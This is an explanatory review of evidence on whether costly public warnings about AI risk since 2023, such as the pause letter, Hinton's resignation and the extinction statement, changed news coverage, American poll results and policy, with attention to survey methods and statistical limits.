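# The measured effects of costly public warnings about AI on opinion and policy

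## The warnings, what they cost, and how an effect can be measured

Since 2023, researchers who helped invent modern artificial intelligence (AI), along with staff and heads of the companies that sell it, have warned the public that it could do great harm. Many lost little by giving these warnings, but others lost a job, shares, reputation or revenue. A costly warning is one that causes whoever gives it to lose something. Pollsters, experimenters and political scientists have gathered evidence on whether the warnings changed what people think about AI and what governments do about it. That evidence is also relevant to a larger step, a lab-level pause, in which one AI company stops training or releasing its strongest models while others may go on.

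The warnings mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2023, the best known was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March, a few months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made the technology familiar to the public.

### Three warnings in spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, and newspapers reported it a week later. This pause letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), it said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The request was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's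 Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff explained that they wanted to pause only the largest training runs of a very small pool of companies, not AI research in general or products already on sale.

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. The letter had leaked before its publication date, and pranksters had added the names of people who never agreed to sign.

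On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on which today's systems rest. He left, he wrote on Twitter, to be able to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, a remark that DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported along with his view that scientists should not scale AI up further until they know whether they can control it. Yet he did not join the call for a pause. In the 

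 interview behind *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he expected more benefit than risk in the short term, said "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", and added that an American halt would hand China a big lead.

The third warning was the extinction statement of 30 May, a 22-word sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the total at more than 350 signatories.

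The statement did not ask for any specific intervention. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message", a remark repeated in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). The statement's brevity brought in signatories who disagreed about remedies, but it makes the effect on policy harder to judge, because no later law is clearly what the statement asked for.

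### What the signatories wanted

The pause letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months, but no six-month pause followed. Whether the letter failed depends on what its signatories hoped for. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) writing for a course, asked some of the earliest signatories what they had hoped for. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

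Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Most were also less worried about human extinction than about more immediate problems such as misinformation, fraud, job losses and the power of a few companies.

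They did want attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan doubted that companies would use it, partly because none could trust the others to slow down too. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, attached no importance to a thousand signatures and hoped to reach regulators, who could act. Joe Kwon would have been content with public attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even without a moratorium.

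A sample of 37 volunteers cannot represent 50,000 people, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Even so, the interviews indicate that changes in opinion and regulation are a fairer test of the letter than whether a pause followed. Signatures are also weak evidence of what people believe if they will sign a text that they dispute line by line.

### Why a cost might make a warning more credible

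The extinction statement faced this difficulty immediately because its most powerful signatories were building the systems they warned about. Goudarzi asked why they kept releasing and improving a technology that frightened them so much. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from harms their companies were already causing. On this view, a warning serves as advertising because a product that might end the world must be powerful.

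Theorists of international relations have long studied how a speaker with a motive to bluff can still be believed. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* gives the usual answer, which is that a resolved person does something costly enough that an unresolved person probably would not do it. Let *c* be the cost of the warning, *b* what an insincere person would gain by being believed, and *B* what a sincere person would gain, including the value of averting the harm. The warning distinguishes sincere people from insincere ones when *b* < *c* ≤ *B*. A company head's signature fails this test if *c* is near zero and *b* includes publicity and a reputation for responsibility.

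Costs also differ in timing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds in a brief on AI. Sunk costs come at the start, such as the salary a researcher gives up by resigning. Tying hands means making a public commitment that is costly only if broken, such as a company's promise to stop at a stated level of danger. Instalment costs come in the future, such as the revenue a company forgoes in each month of a pause. Reducible costs come up front but can be recovered over time, as a paused company might do if its customers returned.

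Research outside AI suggests that people are persuaded by what advocates do as well as what they say. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, studied a programme that promoted home solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than organisers who had not. Those who installed panels may have been more committed and worked harder, so the researchers also ran three randomised experiments with 1,805 people in total, and found the effect again. It worked by changing what people thought the organiser believed, since someone who buys the panels presumably thinks they are worth having.

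The best evidence on how far such credibility carries over to policy support comes from Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*. They recruited 3,646 Americans online and had each read about a talk in which a climate researcher advocated one of six policies. Some read that the researcher had a modest home and a low energy bill, and others that he had a large home and a high energy bill. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher scored +0.51 when described as frugal and +0.07 when described as wasteful. Support for the policy differed by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, which respondents already favoured strongly, the difference was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance. Overall, the researcher's conduct shifted credibility by 22% of the scale's full width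 and policy support by about 5%.

In a second experiment, the same team found that a researcher who had used a lot of energy but then cut back regained most of the lost credibility. The parallel with AI is fairly close. A company head who signs the extinction statement and keeps training AI systems resembles the researcher with the large house, and one who stops training them resembles the researcher who reformed. If the climate result carries over, stopping would restore much of the speaker's credibility but add rather little support for any given law. But the participants were young and liberal by American standards, and they read about a fictional man. Both studies also tested whether advocates followed their own advice, which overlaps with sacrifice but isn't the same.

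Other findings suggest limits to the credibility that a costly warning can earn. *Virtue Discounting*, a psychological study of how people judge good deeds, found that observers may give less credit for a public act than for a private one because they suspect the actor wants a good reputation. A warning must be public to work, so some of this discount is unavoidable. *Controversy matters* measured how a scientist's credibility is associated with the motives people ascribe to the scientist. Suspected personal gain was associated with lower credibility on all four topics, though this association was weaker than the positive one for a wish to serve the public. A cost that only removes the suspicion of greed may therefore add less credibility than one that people see as a sign of public spirit.

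With these qualifications, the warnings can be ranked by cost. Signatures cost the least. A signatory risks some standing among colleagues, and in March 2023 a prankster could sign in someone else's name. Resignation costs more, but how much depends on the person. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and he told the BBC that it was time to retire. Google had bought his company for $44 million in 2013 (Fortune, 2023), so he probably didn't need the salary. A 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage would have risked far more by resigning to give the same warning. Hinton also wanted to praise Google's conduct, and thought the praise would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

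Forfeited shares rank higher, because the sum can be large and the holder can usually keep it by staying silent, as in the OpenAI departures of 2024. Halting revenue ranks highest, because investors, staff and founders all lose by it and competitors may take the customers. Nobody did this in 2023, and OpenAI's pauses of 2026 are the nearest example. This ranking reflects how much is given up, and a ranking by effect could differ. A sacrifice persuades only people who hear of it and see it as a sacrifice, and outsiders can more easily attribute a company's pause to technical trouble than a person's resignation.

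### The path from a warning to a law

A warning can change policy through public opinion only if journalists report it, readers become more worried, that worry matters enough to them relative to their other concerns, and politicians respond. Measuring each step requires different evidence.

| Stage | Suitable evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to news | Counts of articles and web searches around the date | Whether readers took anything in |
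| News to worry | Repeated polls and survey experiments | The cause of a change in polls; how long an experimental effect lasts |
| Worry to salience | Questions about the most important problem | Whether people vote on their answers |
| Salience to law | Process tracing | Whether one case is a guide to others |

A repeated poll asks the same question in the same words at several dates. It can show that opinion changed but cannot by itself show why. To test a cause, researchers can run a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents different texts and compare their answers, as Attari and colleagues did with the two energy bills. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers beyond sampling error must come from the text. The setting is artificial, however, because respondents read every word of a warning that most citizens would scroll past, and they answer minutes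 later. Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long their effects lasted or whether support in a survey leads to political action.

A method between these two uses real events. If something dramatic happens during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2019) sets out the assumptions, chiefly that the two groups would otherwise have answered alike. The method suits events like Hinton's resignation, which few people expected. But standard ways of analysing the data produce too many false positives. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports over 45 million placebo tests, in which researchers looked for an effect where no event had occurred. With standard methods, they found one more than 10% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

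Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone may be sure that AI is dangerous and still vote based on food prices. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory in the research that relies on it. Surveys most often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, according to Good Authority, a political science publication. The answers mix an issue's lasting importance with how badly things seem to be going at the moment. They also depend on what else is in the news, so AI can drop down the list in a recession even if people are just as worried about it as before.

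Even a prominent public worry may not lead to a law. Attari and colleagues cite research by Levine and Kline, who found that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. A warning could therefore lead to a law with hardly any change in the polls, if it influenced the right few hundred people. The way to detect such an effect is process tracing, which tests whether an event caused a decision by examining the steps, documents and timing between them.

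*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts tests of causal claims by what passing or failing them proves. A causal claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, though passing does not confirm it. The most obvious hoop test is timing. Britain published a paper on its approach to AI on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter made the news, and European Union lawmakers were already negotiating their AI rules by then. The claim that the letter caused either initiative therefore fails the test, though the letter could still have influenced later amendments.

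Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a claim, but failing it only weakens the claim somewhat. A cabinet minute in which a minister gives the letter as the reason for a bill would pass. The lack of such a minute would prove little, since ministers seldom record their reasons so clearly. Weaker clues are called straws in the wind. In the week of the letter, an advocacy group called the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the American Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The Future of Life Institute listed this among signs of momentum, but a common cause of the letter and the request would explain the timing equally well. Doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, is rare in politics. In a 2019 addendum, Collier also passed on the political scientist Sherry Zaks's correction that rival explanations need not exclude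 each other. For example, a government may act both because of a warning and because its members have tried ChatGPT.

### Other causes of a change in opinion

ChatGPT makes the warnings' effect especially hard to measure, because it also helped cause them. Its spread gave ordinary people their own reasons to worry, and the progress behind it prompted experts to speak out. Bengio said he signed the pause letter because of the "unexpected acceleration" of AI systems. Worry would therefore have tended to rise in the months around the letter even if nobody had read it. The effect of GPT-4 is even harder to separate from the letter's, since OpenAI released it in the same month.

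Surveys with long gaps between their waves cannot separate these causes. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative Swiss samples of about 1,500 people each, one from January and February 2022 and the other from July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios. The study reasonably associates the fall with the boom that ChatGPT began, but all three warnings of spring 2023 fall within the same gap. An American survey has a similar problem. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) draws on a wave from late 2021 and another from April and May 2023. The public argument over whether LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was sentient took place between the two waves, as did the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter. Hinton resigned during the second wave.

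Fear for jobs is another long-standing cause of public concern about AI. Around the time of the pause letter, the press reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million jobs. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed raised the subject, and so did Hinton, so the warnings and the job fears overlap in both content and timing. Opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house AI's computers, matters more in later years. Very few of the signatories interviewed in 2023 brought up energy or the environment. A resident who has since come to resent a new data centre for its demands on power, water or land may tell a pollster that AI is a concern without having been influenced by Hinton or Bengio.

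Looking at which opinions changed helps somewhat to tell the causes apart. If the extinction statement had its own effect, answers about extinction should have changed more than answers about jobs or electricity bills. Timing also helps, because a warning has a date and a product spreads gradually. But polls can show a sudden change at that date only if they are precise enough.

### How large a change a poll can detect

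Polls interview a sample, so their results vary by chance. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 percentage points for 1,067 people when opinion is evenly split. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which widens the margin. A change between two polls includes the chance error of both, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that its margin may be larger than readers think.

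Suppose a pollster asks twice how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race, a question the polling company YouGov has repeated since 2023. In the first poll 37% are concerned and in the second 43%, each with a published margin of error of 4 points. If the samples are independent, the margin of error on the change is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The observed rise of 6 points is therefore compatible with a true rise of anywhere from about 0.3 to 11.7 points, which is barely enough to conclude that concern rose and leaves the size of the rise almost unknown.

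If a warning moved opinion by 3 points, these two polls would produce a statistically significant result less than one time in five. When they did, the published figure would overstate the effect, because only an observed rise of 5.7 points or more, nearly double the true change, would be significant. To detect a 3-point change four times out of five, a pollster would need simple random samples of roughly 4,400 people at each date, and larger ones if the responses were weighted.

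Sampling is only part of a poll's error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the historical margin of error was 6 to 7 points, about twice the usual published figure. The margin was larger because of faults such as samples that miss part of the population. Some of these faults cancel out when one company repeats the same question by the same method, which is a good reason to prefer repeated polls to comparisons between companies.

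Pew Research Center advises looking at many polls together, since a steady drift across a series can be convincing even when no two neighbouring polls differ significantly. This is sound advice for tracking a slow change, but it makes the effect of a single warning hard to isolate. Averaging ten such polls from before the pause letter and ten from after it would cut the sampling margin on the change to about 1.8 points. But a pollster who asks the question once a month would need twenty months to collect them, and that period would include the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and all three warnings.

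## News coverage and public attention after the warnings

News coverage of AI grew severalfold between 2022 and 2023, and a larger share of it covered AI's dangers. The growth began with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter. Researchers have documented this growth well, but most compare long periods. Attributing a rise to a single letter or resignation requires daily or weekly counts.

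### What researchers count

The simplest measure of attention is the number of articles about AI. This count gives a chatbot review the same weight as a report on human extinction, so many researchers also calculate the share of articles that mention a risk. That share depends heavily on which articles are in the denominator. Existential risk's share of articles about AI's harms is more than twice its share of all articles about AI. A third approach is to count words that express danger or warning, which captures tone as well as topic.

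All of these measure what journalists publish. Web searches and page views come closer to measuring what the public does, but they don't show why, since someone who searches for "AI" may be afraid of it or may want help with an essay.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers used Google to collect 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a bit more than sixfold, although the abstract gives the rise as tenfold. Google may favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the growth.

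The researchers then used software to label the semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A frame is a type of situation that a word calls to mind, together with the roles in it. The word "warning", for example, evokes a frame with a speaker and a topic. From the frames that occurred at least 100 times, they picked out those related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime. These made up 1.76% of all frames before the launch and 2.19% after it. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

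The Warning frame grew most, to about three times its earlier share. The frame covers warnings of any kind, from anyone, and one of the paper's examples is about artists warning against AI-generated images. Its growth is therefore not necessarily a result of the pause letter or Geoffrey Hinton's resignation.

These percentages understate the growth in articles with a danger frame, because total coverage of AI grew too. Roughly 50 such articles appeared each month before the launch, and roughly 377 afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the sixfold growth in coverage would still have raised the number to about 317. Most of the increase therefore came from journalists writing more about AI, and only about 60 articles a month came from the rise in the share that used a danger frame.

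Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the shift came from particular abuses that chatbots made easier, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the later sentences. Any effect of the warnings on the language of the news would most likely appear in these broad or unspecified threats.

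The comparison by Ryazanov and colleagues can't show that the warnings changed news coverage. The researchers split their sample at the launch of ChatGPT, and about four of the six later months had passed when newspapers reported the pause letter. The extinction statement came out one day before the data end. The researchers do not claim that even ChatGPT's launch caused the changes they found. Splitting the later period at 29 March would be a better test of the warnings, though the release of GPT-4 would still make the result hard to interpret.

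### Which risks the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest study of which AI harms journalists write about. It covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published on free national news sites between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that described a negative impact, and sorted the impacts into categories. The existential category includes human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests.

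| Category of risk | All regions | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

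The percentages are shares of articles that named some harm, and one article can count in several rows. Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, or roughly 3% of all the AI articles collected. That is about 35 articles a month across 157 news sites over 34 months. Environmental harm received even less attention, at 1.9%.

GPT-4o made many sorting errors, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had identified. The exact percentages are uncertain, but errors of that size could hardly account for the whole gap between 7% and 51%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms compared with 6.8%.

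Opinion pages may give the subject more room, since their writers choose what to argue about. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces on AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. The researchers classed a piece as long-term if its core argument concerned hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, and as short-term if its core argument concerned a concrete, current problem. They found 11 long-term pieces, 31 short-term ones and 32 that did not argue about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common from January 2023, but the short-term ones increased more.

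Very few people wrote the long-term pieces. Academics alone wrote eight of the 11 and co-wrote two more with people from industry. One mathematician accounted for four. No politician or computer scientist wrote one, although computer scientists were prominent among the signatories of the pause letter. At least one long-term piece, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, over a month before the letter. Max Tegmark, the physicist who initiated the letter, is from Sweden, so one might have expected the argument to be unusually prominent there.

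Smaller studies that use a broader definition produce higher figures. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined articles published up to 20 May 2023 that mentioned both ChatGPT and education. A theme combining vulnerability, fear and existential risk appeared in 17 of 44 articles in Canada's Globe and Mail and in two of 11 in The Economist. These figures don't contradict the 7%, because the theme could include a teacher's unease about essays as well as fear of human extinction.

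### Peaks around the individual warnings

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, come closest to testing the warnings separately, because they counted articles by week. They studied 24,827 English-language articles, published from January 2018 to November 2023, that mentioned large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) or a well-known example of one. They sorted the articles into ten topics, and regulation and security made up 16% of the total.

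Articles on that topic surged in the week of 7 May 2023. The researchers tentatively link the surge to a White House meeting with technology company heads on 4 May. But Hinton had announced his resignation three days before the meeting, and the effects of the two events can't be distinguished in weekly counts. The topic also includes cybersecurity and phishing, so the surge might have little to do with either event.

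The study charts this peak and describes it as lasting one week, but gives no figure for its height. Articles on companies' technical development spiked for two weeks in February 2023, after Google introduced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing. The study describes no surge for the week of the pause letter or that of the extinction statement, but it offers its peaks as examples, so the omission is at most weak evidence that these two warnings drew less coverage than the product launches. The data also don't show whether Hinton's resignation, the costliest of the three warnings, drew more coverage than the other two.

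There is even less evidence on later warnings. Allaham and colleagues' sample includes May 2024, when researchers resigned from OpenAI, but they report only averages for the whole 34 months, which a week-long burst of articles would barely change. All these studies of news content end well before the slowdown calls of September 2026, so they can't be used to compare coverage of those calls with coverage of the 2023 warnings.

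For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for items that contained both "existential risk" and AI. She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase from around 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers since 2007. Elon Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, and Stephen Hawking had warned by 2015 that it could end the human race.

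The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", but that conversation was already at least a decade old. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) made the more modest claim that the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". This is plausible, since many more prominent people voiced such fears after March 2023 than before, but article counts can't easily separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

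### Web searches and page views

Before the warnings, few people looked up the risks that most worried the experts. In early 2023, AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* examined searches for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These searches had roughly quadrupled in two years, but only to about the level of searches for colonising the moon.

Overall interest in AI then rose steeply. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Searches Rocket to the Highest Point in History* (2023) reported 17 million searches for "AI" in January 2023 and 42 million in May, the month of Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. The figures came from a marketing blog, which linked the rise to the launch of ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and Bard. The blog used Google Trends, which reports relative interest rather than numbers of searches, so the totals are rough estimates at best.

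Wikipedia's figures are more reliable because they count actual page views. The ChatGPT article was the most viewed in English in 2023, with 49.5 million views by early December, or about a million a week (Fortune, 2023). In the week of 14 to 20 May, about two weeks after Hinton's resignation, it received 1,575,194 views and ranked first, about 7,000 views ahead of the film Fast X, as Igordebraga, SSSB and Max BuddyRoo (2023) reported in Wikipedia's newspaper. However, the article is about a product, and its readers may not have heard of Hinton.

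Little evidence supports using searches to measure public awareness. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI terms into one monthly index and compares it with the share of people who told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match, but it was based on only three dates. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 60% of the time.

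Search interest can also jump for no apparent reason. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, describes how searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. One suggested cause was a European Union consultation on high-risk AI, but that opened a day after the rise. Public curiosity rarely stops overnight, so the pattern may reflect something other than people's interest. If a similar jump had followed a famous resignation, many observers would have credited the resignation.

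### The dispute over alarmist and uncritical coverage

Critics of the warnings often blame the press for spreading them. Days after the extinction statement, a columnist in Fast Company Middle East complained of "credulous coverage" and said signatories had gone unchallenged as they delivered science fiction on television. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* described human extinction from AI as one of the year's most prominent trends. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which opposes strict rules for AI, asserts that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed".

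That last claim is wrong about the news as a whole. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, articles on AI's harms mentioned societal risks seven times as often as existential ones. Xian and colleagues' software rated 66% of articles neutral in tone and 28% positive, which leaves about 6% negative. Those figures probably overstate how positive journalism is, because about one article in eight came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which mostly distribute companies' press releases. Even so, the correction would have to be very large for the figures to show panic.

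Older research suggests why the tone was so mild. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews studies of who shapes reporting on AI. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of journalists' sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, concludes that reporters often take the industry's claims at face value. Most of his evidence predates ChatGPT, and he notes that British headlines from early 2023 alternated between AI's promise and its imminent danger.

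The complaint that reporters were credulous is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how they handled the warnings rather than how many articles they wrote. Journalists could have devoted 7% of their articles on harm to extinction without questioning the risk in any of them. A press that follows industry's lead might be especially prone to this, since company heads were among the extinction statement's signatories. Reporters used to repeating what such people say about their products may well repeat what they say about the dangers. Testing the complaint would require counting how many articles about each warning quoted a critic or mentioned the signatories' commercial interests, which the studies of overall coverage did not do.

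Magalhães and Smit studied how The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. They published the study in *Digital Journalism*, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises it. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but the researchers reject the idea that journalists simply hyped the technology. They found a recurring assumption that AI's arrival was unavoidable and only its course uncertain. Magalhães argues that this assumption served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

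Their finding concerns themes, so it doesn't show how many articles treated AI as inevitable. If that assumption was as common as they suggest, it would have weakened the pause letter in particular, because readers could learn that experts were afraid and still conclude that nobody could stop developing AI. A company that halted its own training would challenge the assumption more directly than another letter would, although reporters could still point to rivals that carried on.

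## What repeated polls show since 2023

Americans became much more uneasy about AI between 2022 and 2023, while news coverage of it was growing fast, and have stayed about as uneasy since. Concern that AI could end the human race was already high when YouGov first asked about it in April 2023. It fell over the next year and a half, but by April 2026 it had returned to its starting level. Few pollsters have repeated their questions for long enough to show such changes, a problem that Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* also describes. The main series are all American, so they can't show whether the warnings changed opinion elsewhere.

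### Concern about human extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first result is in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov asked a smaller sample the same question in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a YouGov survey from the end of 2024, and the later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). Each total below includes people who were very or somewhat concerned.

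| Date of poll | Respondents | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | — | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The recent polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, while the first had a much larger sample and a margin of about 1 point. Sampling error therefore can't explain the 10-point fall by December 2024, or all of the recovery by April 2026. The rise from 37% to 43% in spring 2025 is close to the limit of what sampling error could produce.

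The share of people who were very concerned varied less. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026.

### The missing baseline

None of these polls measured opinion before the warnings. YouGov first asked the question five days after newspapers reported the pause letter, and in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Just before it, YouGov asked respondents how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and also asked them about a pause. The pause question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened respondents.

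After critics pointed this out on social media, YouGov ran the second poll of April 2023 to see how much the order mattered. It moved the pause question to after the extinction question, asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let respondents answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%. Question order therefore probably did little to inflate the first figure, although the new version opened by asking about the end of humanity, which could also have influenced answers. Neither poll measured what people thought before the letter.

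Comparing results from different pollsters is a rough substitute. In January 2023 Monmouth University polled 805 Americans, and in April Rethink Priorities (2023), a research nonprofit, asked two very similar questions. Support for a federal agency to regulate AI was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in the later one, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 41% in the first and 31% in the second. Differences in method are a likelier explanation for these changes than the letter and GPT-4, which would have had to make Americans both keener to regulate AI and more optimistic about it. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities offered a finer range of answers about harm and benefit.

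It is also unclear what people mean by "concerned". Rethink Priorities pointed out that a respondent might be reporting how likely extinction seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. In YouGov's second poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, but 46% then said they were concerned about extinction by AI. Taken literally, those two results are incompatible, since extinction by AI is one kind of extinction.

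More specific questions produce much lower figures. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to do so within 50 years. When asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

These weaknesses matter less for measuring changes over time, if people misread the question in the same way at each date. But the surrounding questions changed. In the published results for April 2026, the extinction-concern question is the last of 30 and follows a list of 15 possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and mass surveillance. Respondents who had just rated ten of those harms might have been more likely to say that extinction concerned them too.

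### The rise in 2025

Extinction was one of several worries that grew by similar amounts when concern about AI began to recover. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47% between December 2024 and June 2025, while concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. Between March and June 2025, the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%. Worries about creativity and face-to-face contact also rose by 5 points each.

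A more pessimistic second sample is unlikely to explain why nearly every answer moved by 5 or 6 points between the two polls, because in April 2026 all four of those figures were within a point of their June 2025 level. Americans' general opinion of AI seems to have worsened, and concern about extinction rose along with it. A warning about extinction would probably not move so many answers by about the same amount.

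### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about extinction. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned and 44% of conservatives. The 19-point rise among liberals is larger than any change in the national figure. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, since even with only 250 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points before weighting.

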